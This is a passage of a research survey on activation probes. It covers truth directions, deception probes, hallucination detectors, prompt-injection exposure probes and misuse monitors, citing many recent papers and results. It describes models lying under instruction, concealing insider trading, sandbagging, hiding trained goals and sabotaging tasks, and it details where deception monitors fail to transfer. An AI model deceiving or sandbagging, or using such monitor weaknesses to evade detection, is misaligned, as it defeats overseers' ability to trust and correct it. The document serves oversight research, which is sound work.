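Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all the domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain, and the next few also worked across domains. They then removed these general directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

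Another experiment erased all the information a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, but now transferred to only some of the other domains. The results suggest a set of partly overlapping directions, most of them shared by several domains.

A domain-specific direction may track a spurious feature of the statements rather than a kind of truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false counterparts, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced such features. For example, if certain wording appeared only in the false fictional statements, a direction that tracked this wording would look like a direction for fictional truth.

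Steering gives some evidence against this for factual domains. Ying and colleagues added their directions to a layer of Llama-8B. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer, so steering strengthened knowledge the model already had and seldom corrected a mistake.

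The comparison favoured the domain-specific directions, because many came from factual datasets and the test was factual. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues took their directions from trained classifiers, whereas Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that a difference of means over the same domains might have had a stronger effect. The experiment therefore shows that a direction can be good for detecting falsehood in many domains and bad for steering, but it doesn't rule out that models use a general representation of truth.

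### Instructions and difficulty

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and varied how much work it takes to check a statement. The easiest tasks used statements about one city, their negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Harder tasks required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The arithmetic tasks used equations with one, two or three operations. They presented each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?", with "Answer:" at the end, and probed the last token.

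The table gives AUROCs at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. "City facts" are the three easiest tasks.

| Training task | Test task | Instruction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | City facts | no | 0.96 |
| One operation | City facts | yes | 1.00 |
| Two operations | City facts | yes | 0.96 |
| Two operations | Three operations | either | below 0.65 |
| Counting two cities | Counting five cities | no | 0.57 |
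| Counting five cities | Counting five cities | no | 0.82 |

The probe for two operations transferred only weakly to city facts without the instruction and much better with it, but none of the instructions fixed transfer to the harder counting tasks. The instruction also changed the probes' directions. For city facts, the directions with and without it were nearly orthogonal by ordinary cosine similarity, while differently worded instructions gave similar directions.

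Replacing the question with random words of the same length did not produce the same improvement in transfer. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave nearly the same directions as no instruction. This may be because the model computes a verdict at the last token only when it is about to output one. The benefit also varied between models. In two Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to city facts.

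Accuracy on the counting tasks fell when the list grew from two cities to three. The model can check two cities separately, much as it does for two statements joined by "and", but it has to keep a count for a longer list. Harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute to the drop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models themselves could answer the questions, and the largest model had about 9 billion parameters, so more capable models may well do better.

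### Whether the probe, the data or the model is at fault

When a probe fails on a new domain, training another probe on that domain helps to locate the problem. If the new probe also fails, the model may not have worked out the answer, or the answer may be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. This could explain the results for three operations, where even a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of only 0.59 with the instruction. If the new probe succeeds, the information was available and the original probe did not use it, as in the five-city counting task, where a probe trained on that task reached 0.82.

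In the second case, the training data are often the cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues, these probes transferred robustly between tasks, whereas probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new datasets.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, with Bürger as a co-author, give more specific evidence. They tested eight earlier probes, all linear and differing mainly in their training data, on datasets that set truth against another property. In one, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer breaks it. In another, examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained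 a linear probe on elementary facts and added answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. It needed training data in which truth and compliance come apart, but no new kind of probe.

The type of probe still matters when several directions fit the training data, as Bürger and colleagues' comparison with logistic regression shows. Which directions are available depends on the model's size and training, the layer and the prompt. On this evidence, when probes fail to transfer between statements a model can judge, the most common cause is training data that do not separate truth from features that usually accompany it. For statements that need several steps of computation, the limit may be the model itself. A failed transfer alone does not show that a model lacks a shared representation of truth.

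## Deception probes and the choice of subspace

A deception probe should detect when a model says something it believes to be false or tries to mislead in some other way. This target differs from that of a truth probe, because a model can say something false by mistake without deceiving anyone. Deception probes often fail on kinds of deception that were not in their training data, and researchers have recently tested whether restricting them to a small subspace of the activations helps.

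### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely copied method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B simple factual statements as if the model had written them, each following an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They then trained a logistic regression on the residual stream to tell the two instructions apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe is trained on "The blue whale is the", for example, but not on the word that makes the statement true or false.

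The test data came from scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive, including:

- Roleplaying, where the model plays a character who has an opportunity to lie;
- Insider Trading Report, where the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information;
- Insider Trading Confirm, where the model has hidden its use of inside information and the user asks it to confirm that it used none;
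- Sandbagging, where the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe had AUROCs of at least 0.96 and caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the method and found a discrepancy in the code that sets this threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code took the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled across all the chat responses. After they corrected the code, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

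Pooling tokens can make a threshold too low if the highest-scoring responses are short. Suppose 950 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and 50 have 10 tokens each, all scoring 1. The short responses supply only 0.26% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile is about 0. A threshold there flags all 50 short responses, giving a false-positive rate of at least 5%.

A low false-positive rate on ordinary chat also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues used the same prompts to train a probe on Gemma-2-9B and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged as deceptive a truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX, which the model gave after being told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the model's role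 calls for a lie.

The probe's AUROC on Gemma-2-9B ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false to 0.374 on a set of questions that pressured it to contradict known facts. On Sandbagging it was 0.518. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.797, but this choice relied on labels from the test data. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

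Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, even where the original probe was near chance.

### From roleplay to insider trading and sandbagging

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether a probe can transfer better if it uses only some of the principal components of its training data. They trained on the Roleplaying dataset (the source) and tested on the other three datasets listed above (the targets). GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 231 training examples, 172 of them deceptive.

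They took the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged it over each response, and standardised every coordinate using the source data. They then computed the source data's principal components and kept the 100 with the most variance. All their probes were logistic regressions. The table compares a probe trained on all coordinates of the source data with probes trained on each target's own data, restricted to the 100 source components.

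| Target | Honest / deceptive examples | AUROC, source-trained | AUROC, target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 38 / 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The paper lists the three target-trained scores without naming the datasets, so the table assumes they follow the paper's usual order. Whatever the order, the scores show that the 100 components contain a direction that works well on each target. A probe trained on roleplay learns a different direction.

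### The greedy search

Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to test whether training on the source labels could find a good direction when the probe had fewer components to choose from. The search starts with none of the 100 components selected. At each step, it adds each remaining component in turn to those already selected, trains a probe on the source labels using only that set, and measures the probe's AUROC on the target. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most and stops when no addition raises it by more than 0.001.

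The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The resulting probes reached an AUROC of 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of the target-trained probes. The weights of the resulting probes all came from the roleplay data, so removing components was enough to correct most of the failure.

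The search uses target labels to choose the components, so these scores don't fairly predict performance on new data. Yoo and Skapars chose the components on four fifths of the target data and tested on the remaining fifth, which prevents the search from fitting the test examples. But someone monitoring for an unfamiliar kind of deception would have no target labels, and if they did, they could train on the target data directly. Yoo and Skapars call the result an upper bound, but a better subset could exist, because the search adds one component at a time and tries only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

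The chosen components also varied between targets. When Yoo and Skapars reran the search on each full target dataset, no component appeared in all three of the sets they list, and the two insider-trading sets had none in common. Five components appeared in two sets, compared with about four expected for random sets of the same sizes. Several subsets may work almost equally well, so different choices don't rule out a common subspace. Still, the search found a good subset for each target but little evidence that one small subset works for all of them.

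### Why simple rankings fail

Yoo and Skapars tried three simpler ways to choose the same number of components. Choosing the components with the most variance did as well as the greedy search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did well. The highest-variance components may mostly reflect topic or style, much as they reflected types of name in the data on places and dates.

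Selecting components by their weight in the source-trained probe, multiplied by their standard deviation, did no better than using all the coordinates. This method keeps whatever the probe already relies on, including any spurious features. Ten of its top 15 components were among the 12 with the most variance, whereas those 12 filled only 3 of the 35 places in the greedy sets. Squared penalties tend to favour high-variance directions, which is consistent with this result, but multiplying by the standard deviation also raises the rank of high-variance components.

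The third ranking ordered components by their weights in a probe trained on the target data. A new probe, trained on the source data with only the top components, did well on Insider Trading Report but worse than chance on Sandbagging. This may be because some components separate honest from deceptive responses in both the source data and Sandbagging, but in opposite directions.

Suppose component A is 2 for lies and −2 for honest answers in the source data, but these signs are reversed in the target data. Component B is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers in both. A target-trained probe ranks A first because A separates the target classes more widely. But a probe trained on both components in the source data has the direction (2, 1), so it scores lies in the target data as 2 × (−2) + 1 = −3 and misclassifies every case. Using B alone would classify them all correctly. The greedy search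 would leave out A, because it tests how each component behaves with weights learned from the source.

### Choosing components from their descriptions

Yoo and Skapars then had GPT-5-mini choose components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, it read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They prompted it to give low ratings to components that captured quirks of wording. No component scored above 6 out of 10, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.

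A source-trained probe on these 19 components reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, up from 0.706. This closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search:

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.78

On Sandbagging, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. On Insider Trading Confirm, there was too little room for improvement to compare the methods. The 19 components the model chose did better on every target than the 19 with the most variance, and better than the 81 it did not choose. A comparison with random sets of 19 would have shown more directly how much the descriptions contributed.

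The descriptions add information that the source labels lack. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a contrast that could plausibly matter in any interrogation. A component that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status scored only 3, although the greedy search had picked it for two targets. Some scores were hard to justify, such as the 6 and 4 given to two components that both contrasted denial with admission. Language-model judgements were similarly unreliable in the earlier attempt to prune sparse autoencoder latents.

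All these results come from one model, one layer and one source dataset, and the large gain from descriptions comes from a single target. A different source might have different spurious features, or lack a component that the target needs. Yoo and Skapars did not change any of the components while the model was running, so it is unknown whether the model uses them to deceive.

### Building the subspace from personas

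Another approach takes the subspace from separate data designed to vary in honesty. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same set of questions in 16 personas: eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact-checker), and its default persona. They averaged the activations for each persona and computed the principal components of the 16 averages. They trained probes on ordinary deception datasets using only the first three components.

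These probes transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of training and test datasets. Some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, as one would expect if the three components left out features specific to that dataset. The test sets were small, with 40 to 201 deception examples each.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, rebuilt the direction between the average honest and deceptive activations for Llama-3.3-70B. They tested it on data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. On a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, which means it usually ranked honest answers above lies.

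Adding new characters, including some who denied knowledge they had and others who really didn't know, improved the ranking, but mainly because the new direction responded to the words of a denial. In comparisons limited to lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording, the main persona directions did no better than random ones on the Llama and Qwen models.

Al Zami and colleagues partly solved this problem with a different contrast. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and added the same scripted denial after each. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. A subspace built to capture deception can capture its usual wording instead if the wording differs between the honest and deceptive examples.

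On three of the four models, the middle-layer direction from the wider set of characters transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. On Llama, its gain over the original direction was no larger than adding random characters could produce. When Al Zami and colleagues excluded false denials of knowledge, the direction scored 0.917 and a probe trained on all the other datasets together scored 0.915. Varied training data can therefore bring much the same benefit as choosing a subspace. Neither approach detected lies reliably. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors tested caught half of the lies on any model.

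### Responses the model did not write

Researchers call a training response on-policy if the monitored model generated it, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or a fixed script. The original instruction-pair probe uses off-policy statements because deceptive responses are hard to collect and a script gives exact control over the wording. But the activations then come from a model processing text it might never have generated. If a different model generated the deceptive examples but not the honest ones, the probe might learn to detect that model's style rather than deception.

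In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) compared ways of producing training responses for eight behaviours, including deception. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the choice of method mattered much more for some behaviours than others, and most for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. Deception is one such behaviour, and it also had the largest fall in AUROC of the eight when the test data came from a different domain. Kirch and colleagues concluded that closing such a gap may require much more varied training data.

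On-policy data alone do not solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that models had told under pressure, then fine-tuned whole Gemma-3 models, rather than training probes, to recognise their own lies. The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Transfer seemed to depend on superficial similarity. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay. The labels were also a problem, since a check by another language model changed about a quarter of them.

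Off-policy data can also work well if it is varied enough. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced between honest and deceptive responses. None came from Qwen3.5-397B, but their best probes on that model reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting hidden sabotage by an AI agent, slightly above the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved as they added training data. They also asked the model after each action whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and this choice of question improved the probes' performance.

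Hollinsworth and colleagues' results also suggest an explanation for an earlier failure. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief or goal, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed what it believed. On these models, the instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues' most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.995 at distinguishing lies from true statements when both were the same denial of a hidden goal. The information was evidently present, although the two probes differed in both design and data.

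How varied the training data must be probably depends on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on synthetic conversations of several kinds and tested them on kinds left out of training. Probes for high-stakes situations still got 95% of the improvement that training on every kind gave, but probes for whether a reply follows instructions got only two thirds. Deception seems closer to instruction-following, since detectors trained on one kind of lie work poorly on others.

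### Whether this favours sparse probes

In the greedy search, 8 to 15 components out of 100 were enough. This result favours a small subspace, which is different from the small set of neurons or latents that a sparse probe uses. Each component is a weighted sum of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, so a probe on ten components can still have a non-zero weight on every coordinate.

A sparsity penalty would also choose components by how much they reduce the loss on source data. If the strongest source features are spurious, it will tend to keep them, as the lasso did in the earlier worked example. Yoo and Skapars did not train a probe with an L1 penalty. In their closest test, they kept the components with the largest weighted contribution in the source-trained probe, and this brought no improvement. Keeping fewer components helped when the choice was based on target labels or written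 descriptions.

Latents from a sparse autoencoder have not solved the problem either. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using either the activations of Gemma-2-27B or the corresponding latents, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. The table shows the AUROCs for logistic regression.

| Type of lie | Activations | Latents |
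|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These probes could use any number of latents, so this does not test k-sparse probes. The latents gave no advantage, but most scores are at or below chance, so small differences between the columns are hard to interpret. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, scored between 0.61 and 0.92 with either representation.

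## Hallucination detection and the value of nonlinear probes

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers have built increasingly complicated probes to detect hallucinations, but Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that most of this complexity is unnecessary.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three datasets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. In a paired design, each prompt appears once with a factual answer and once with a hallucinated one, both supplied by the dataset. The model reads the text, and the probe receives the activation at the last token.

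### Removing the difference of means

Let m be the mean activation for hallucinated answers minus the mean for factual ones. Lee and colleagues computed m on the training data, then gave logistic probes different parts of the activations. The table shows the results averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All coordinates, with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
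| All coordinates, no penalty | 0.928 |
| m and four other directions | 0.891 |
| m only | 0.834 |
| Everything except m | 0.499 |

Removing m from an activation x means subtracting its projection:

x − (x·m / ‖m‖²) m

Detection then fell to chance, and Lee and colleagues concluded that m is necessary for detection. But a linear probe would fall to chance on this test for any concept, because the subtraction makes the two class means equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. For a convex loss such as logistic loss, a linear classifier's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation equalled its class mean, and those means are now identical. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already used the same subtraction to hide protected attributes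 from linear classifiers.

Computing m on training data alone does not make the test more informative. A linear probe trained on what remains sees equal class means, so its best weights are all zero and it scores at chance on any test set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns privacy researchers about the same problem and adds that a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept.

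The earlier example with truth t and an unrelated property f shows how little we can learn from the test. The activation was (t + 1.2f, 1.6f), and the difference of means was (2, 0). A probe on that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.75, while the best linear probe has an AUROC of 1. Removing the difference-of-means direction leaves only 1.6f, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If we instead remove the best probe's direction, (4, −3), a new probe can reach 0.75 using the remaining 0.6t + 2f. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found similar recovery in small sequence models that tracked quantities such as bracket depth. After Jiang deleted a probe's own direction, a refitted probe regained the original accuracy in every case.

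The direction m alone scores 0.834, achieving 74% of the best probe's advantage over chance. This one direction carries most of the usable signal, but a good detector needs others too.

### Estimating the covariance

LDA needs the inverse of the within-class covariance, which is hard to estimate here. For TruthfulQA, each probe had about 3,300 training examples, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. With FaithDial's roughly 4,700 training examples, the inverse exists but is very unreliable.

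*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* explains why. Suppose activations with p coordinates really have a variance of 1 in every direction, and we estimate the covariance from n examples. The estimated variances along its principal components spread over roughly

(1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))²

With 4,096 coordinates and 4,678 examples, the estimated variances range from 0.004 to 3.7 times the true ones. LDA divides by these estimates, so it gives the most underestimated direction about 240 times the weight it should have, and the probe's output is mostly noise.

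Shrinkage LDA reduces this spread. If we take 80% of each estimated variance and add 0.2, the range becomes 0.20 to 3.2, so the largest is now 16 times the smallest instead of 900 times. Lee and colleagues used the Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates how much to shrink from the data and shrinks more when sampling noise is large. The resulting probe reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between m alone and the best probe:

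(0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.73

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance, not any useful nonlinearity. However, the gap is between two linear probes, so the 73% measures how much a linear probe gains from correcting for other variation once the estimate is stable, not how much a nonlinear probe would add. Their better evidence about nonlinearity is that an MLP probe with 256 hidden units differed from the penalised logistic probe by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations.

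The strength of the penalty can determine whether logistic regression scores above or below an MLP probe. On chat versions of the three models, an MLP probe at the best layer scored 0.950, while logistic regression scored 0.935 with a common default penalty and 0.957 with a penalty 1,000 times stronger.

L2 penalties bias probes toward high-variance directions, which also seems to help on this task. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction before fitting the logistic probe, its AUROC fell to 0.790.

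### Twelve alternatives and several layers

Lee and colleagues compared logistic regression with twelve more elaborate methods. One of them aligns the activations of two datasets, so it has no score within a single dataset. The other eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression. One of these eleven scored 0.773 using only 12 numbers that describe how the length of the activation vector changes from layer to layer.

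These results show that discarding most of the activation loses information. They are weaker evidence against complex detectors in general, because Lee and colleagues built the alternatives to test particular ideas, not to compete with the best detectors. Some methods outside the twelve came closer, including a probe on five partial least squares components, which scored 0.941, and one that uses attention to combine layers, which scored 0.928.

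A sparse probe on 200 of the residual stream's coordinates reached 0.933, but only four of its top 20 coordinates were the same in all five training splits. Even 100 random coordinates gave 0.840, slightly more than m alone. Many coordinates evidently carry overlapping information, like the redundant neurons in the earlier example.

Lee and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each layer, used cross-validation to find the best five, and averaged their predictions. This scored 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight. The advantage is mainly that averaging works well without needing to know the best layer in advance, since always using the middle layer scored 0.941 and always using the last scored 0.918. Joining an early, a middle and a late layer into one long vector scored only 0.870, possibly because this triples the number of coordinates without adding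 examples.

### What the paired design contributes

A paired design makes the difference of means, m, easier to estimate because m averages the differences between answers to the same prompts, so the prompts' contribution cancels out. If prompts contribute variance τ² and answers contribute variance σ² along one coordinate, m has variance 2σ²/n with n pairs, compared with 2(σ² + τ²)/n with n unrelated examples of each class.

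The design can also introduce differences unrelated to truth into the mean difference m, such as differences in style between hallucinated and factual answers. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the main cause, since length alone distinguished the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at most 0.61. They also found that adding m to Qwen2.5-7B's activations changed how truthfully it answered multiple-choice questions, while adding random directions had no consistent effect. This suggests that m contains more than style, at least in one model and dataset.

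In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) also used supplied answers and found that linear and MLP probes scored within 0.01 of each other in all 12 model-dataset combinations. This adds only modest support, because each dataset had at most 400 items and half of the linear scores were already 0.997 or higher.

In a pilot with the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found that the paired direction did not transfer to answers the model wrote itself. Its AUROC was 0.477 on 817 generated answers to TruthfulQA, compared with 0.943 for the best-layer probe on paired answers. The pilot tested only whether this direction transfers, so errors in generated answers might still produce a mean shift in another direction.

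Transfer between the paired datasets was also limited. Probes on Mistral-7B averaged 0.703 when adapted with 500 examples from the target dataset, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target. The mean differences of separate datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, while those of two halves of TruthfulQA with different topics had a similarity of 0.85. Lee and colleagues infer that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so a dataset artefact would produce the same pattern.

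In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed activations at the ends of sentences in models' own reasoning to predict whether it would reach the right answer. A single linear probe was about 69% accurate. Sorting the activations into clusters and training a linear probe for each raised accuracy to about 78%. The combined probe is nonlinear because the direction it reads depends on the cluster. They suggest that correctness has a different direction in, for example, planning than in recalling facts. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, since a probe can be accurate in a cluster where most of the reasoning is right by always predicting "right".

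### Exposure to prompt injection

Results from another detection task favour linear probes on data that differs clearly from the training data. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent reads through a tool. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect such attacks in the latest tool result, whether or not the agent obeyed them.

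They trained on eight combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new. The table gives AUROCs on this test over four layers.

| Probe | Input | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one layer | 0.964 | 0.948–0.972 |
| Linear | three adjacent layers joined | 0.956 | 0.921–0.971 |
| MLP | one layer | not given | 0.892–0.947 |
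| Residual MLP | one layer | 0.897 | 0.810–0.955 |
| Residual MLP | three adjacent layers joined | 0.909 | 0.888–0.936 |

A residual MLP adds each block's input to its output. The ordinary MLP's best layer scored slightly below the linear probe's worst. The flexible probes may have fitted details specific to the eight training combinations. However, all the probes used the same training settings, and changing these settings moved the scores of individual linear probes between 0.912 and 0.974. Dong and colleagues might have narrowed the gap by tuning the MLPs separately.

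Results for medical answers are more mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes trained on textbook prose on other styles of writing. An MLP scored 0.037 higher on average than logistic regression. The paper dismisses this gain because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 cases, but overlapping intervals do not show that two probes perform equally well.

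The difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on the least familiar style. The paper's explanation is that the L2 penalty made the logistic probe fit textbook prose too closely. That seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. An overly weak penalty would explain the result better.

### An MLP that transferred better

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* contains the clearest result in favour of nonlinear probes. The researchers had three small chat models answer questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes at that word to predict whether it judged the answer correctly. They chose which layer to probe using only TriviaQA, then tested the probes on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A dash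 marks a score they could not distinguish from chance.

| Model | Test data | MLP | Logistic regression | LDA | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | PopQA | 0.65 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
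| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The MLP won five of the six comparisons, and poor covariance estimates do not explain its advantage. With 280 to 600 training examples per coordinate, the estimated variances in the earlier calculation would be within about 12% of their true values. The Ledoit–Wolf method therefore applied almost no shrinkage, and tuning the amount changed the AUROC on TriviaQA by at most 0.010.

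The label's definition gives the MLP an advantage. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The probe has to predict the product ct. If the activation held c and t only along separate directions, every linear probe would be at chance but an MLP could still succeed, as in the earlier example of two features that agree or disagree. LDA did better than chance, so the models must partly compute ct themselves. The MLP may be computing the rest, in which case its advantage does not show that the models represent correctness nonlinearly.

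The researchers balanced the data so that no property of the answer alone could predict the label, but this protects a linear probe from relying on such properties better than it protects an MLP. For example, if correct answers tend to be short, length alone does not predict ct, but an MLP could combine length with t to help predict it. The researchers leave open whether their MLP uses such combinations.

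The same probes were also tested on TriviaQA answers without the appended word. On Gemma, the MLP still detected correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for LDA, so it had learned something that did not depend on the word. On Llama and Qwen, the MLP's performance was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The transferable signal was also spread over many directions. When the researchers limited Gemma's MLP to the 64 directions along which the training activations were largest, it kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 256 directions, it lost nothing on PopQA. A probe restricted to a few high-variance directions can therefore keep most of its performance on one new dataset and lose much of it on another.

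The amount of training data may also matter, since these MLPs were trained on at least 643,000 examples. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on two smaller datasets. With 565 examples, the MLP had a lower F1 in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, its F1 was higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets also covered different concepts, so size may not be the only cause. A large number of examples is also not enough if they are too similar. Dong and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of examples, but these came from only eight combinations of environment, attack and instructions.

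## Misuse monitors that read whole conversations

Companies that run language models use probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A misuse monitor has to classify whole conversations, where the harmful part may be a few tokens among thousands. Harmful conversations are also so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 that are harmful and about 10,000 that are harmless, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If it flagged only 0.1% of harmless conversations, one flag in 12 would be correct. AUROC is a poor guide for such monitors because it averages over all false-positive rates, most of which are far too high to use. Researchers therefore often report the share of harmful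 cases a monitor catches at a fixed low false-positive rate.

### How length affects pooling

In the earlier pooling example, one token scored 10 and the other 99 scored −1 each, and a mean probe missed the text. If the text has 10,000 tokens instead, the mean is −0.9989, compared with −1 for a text without the important token. The mean scores of harmless texts on different topics probably differ by much more than this gap of 0.0011. About 909 tokens would have to score 10 to bring the mean to zero.

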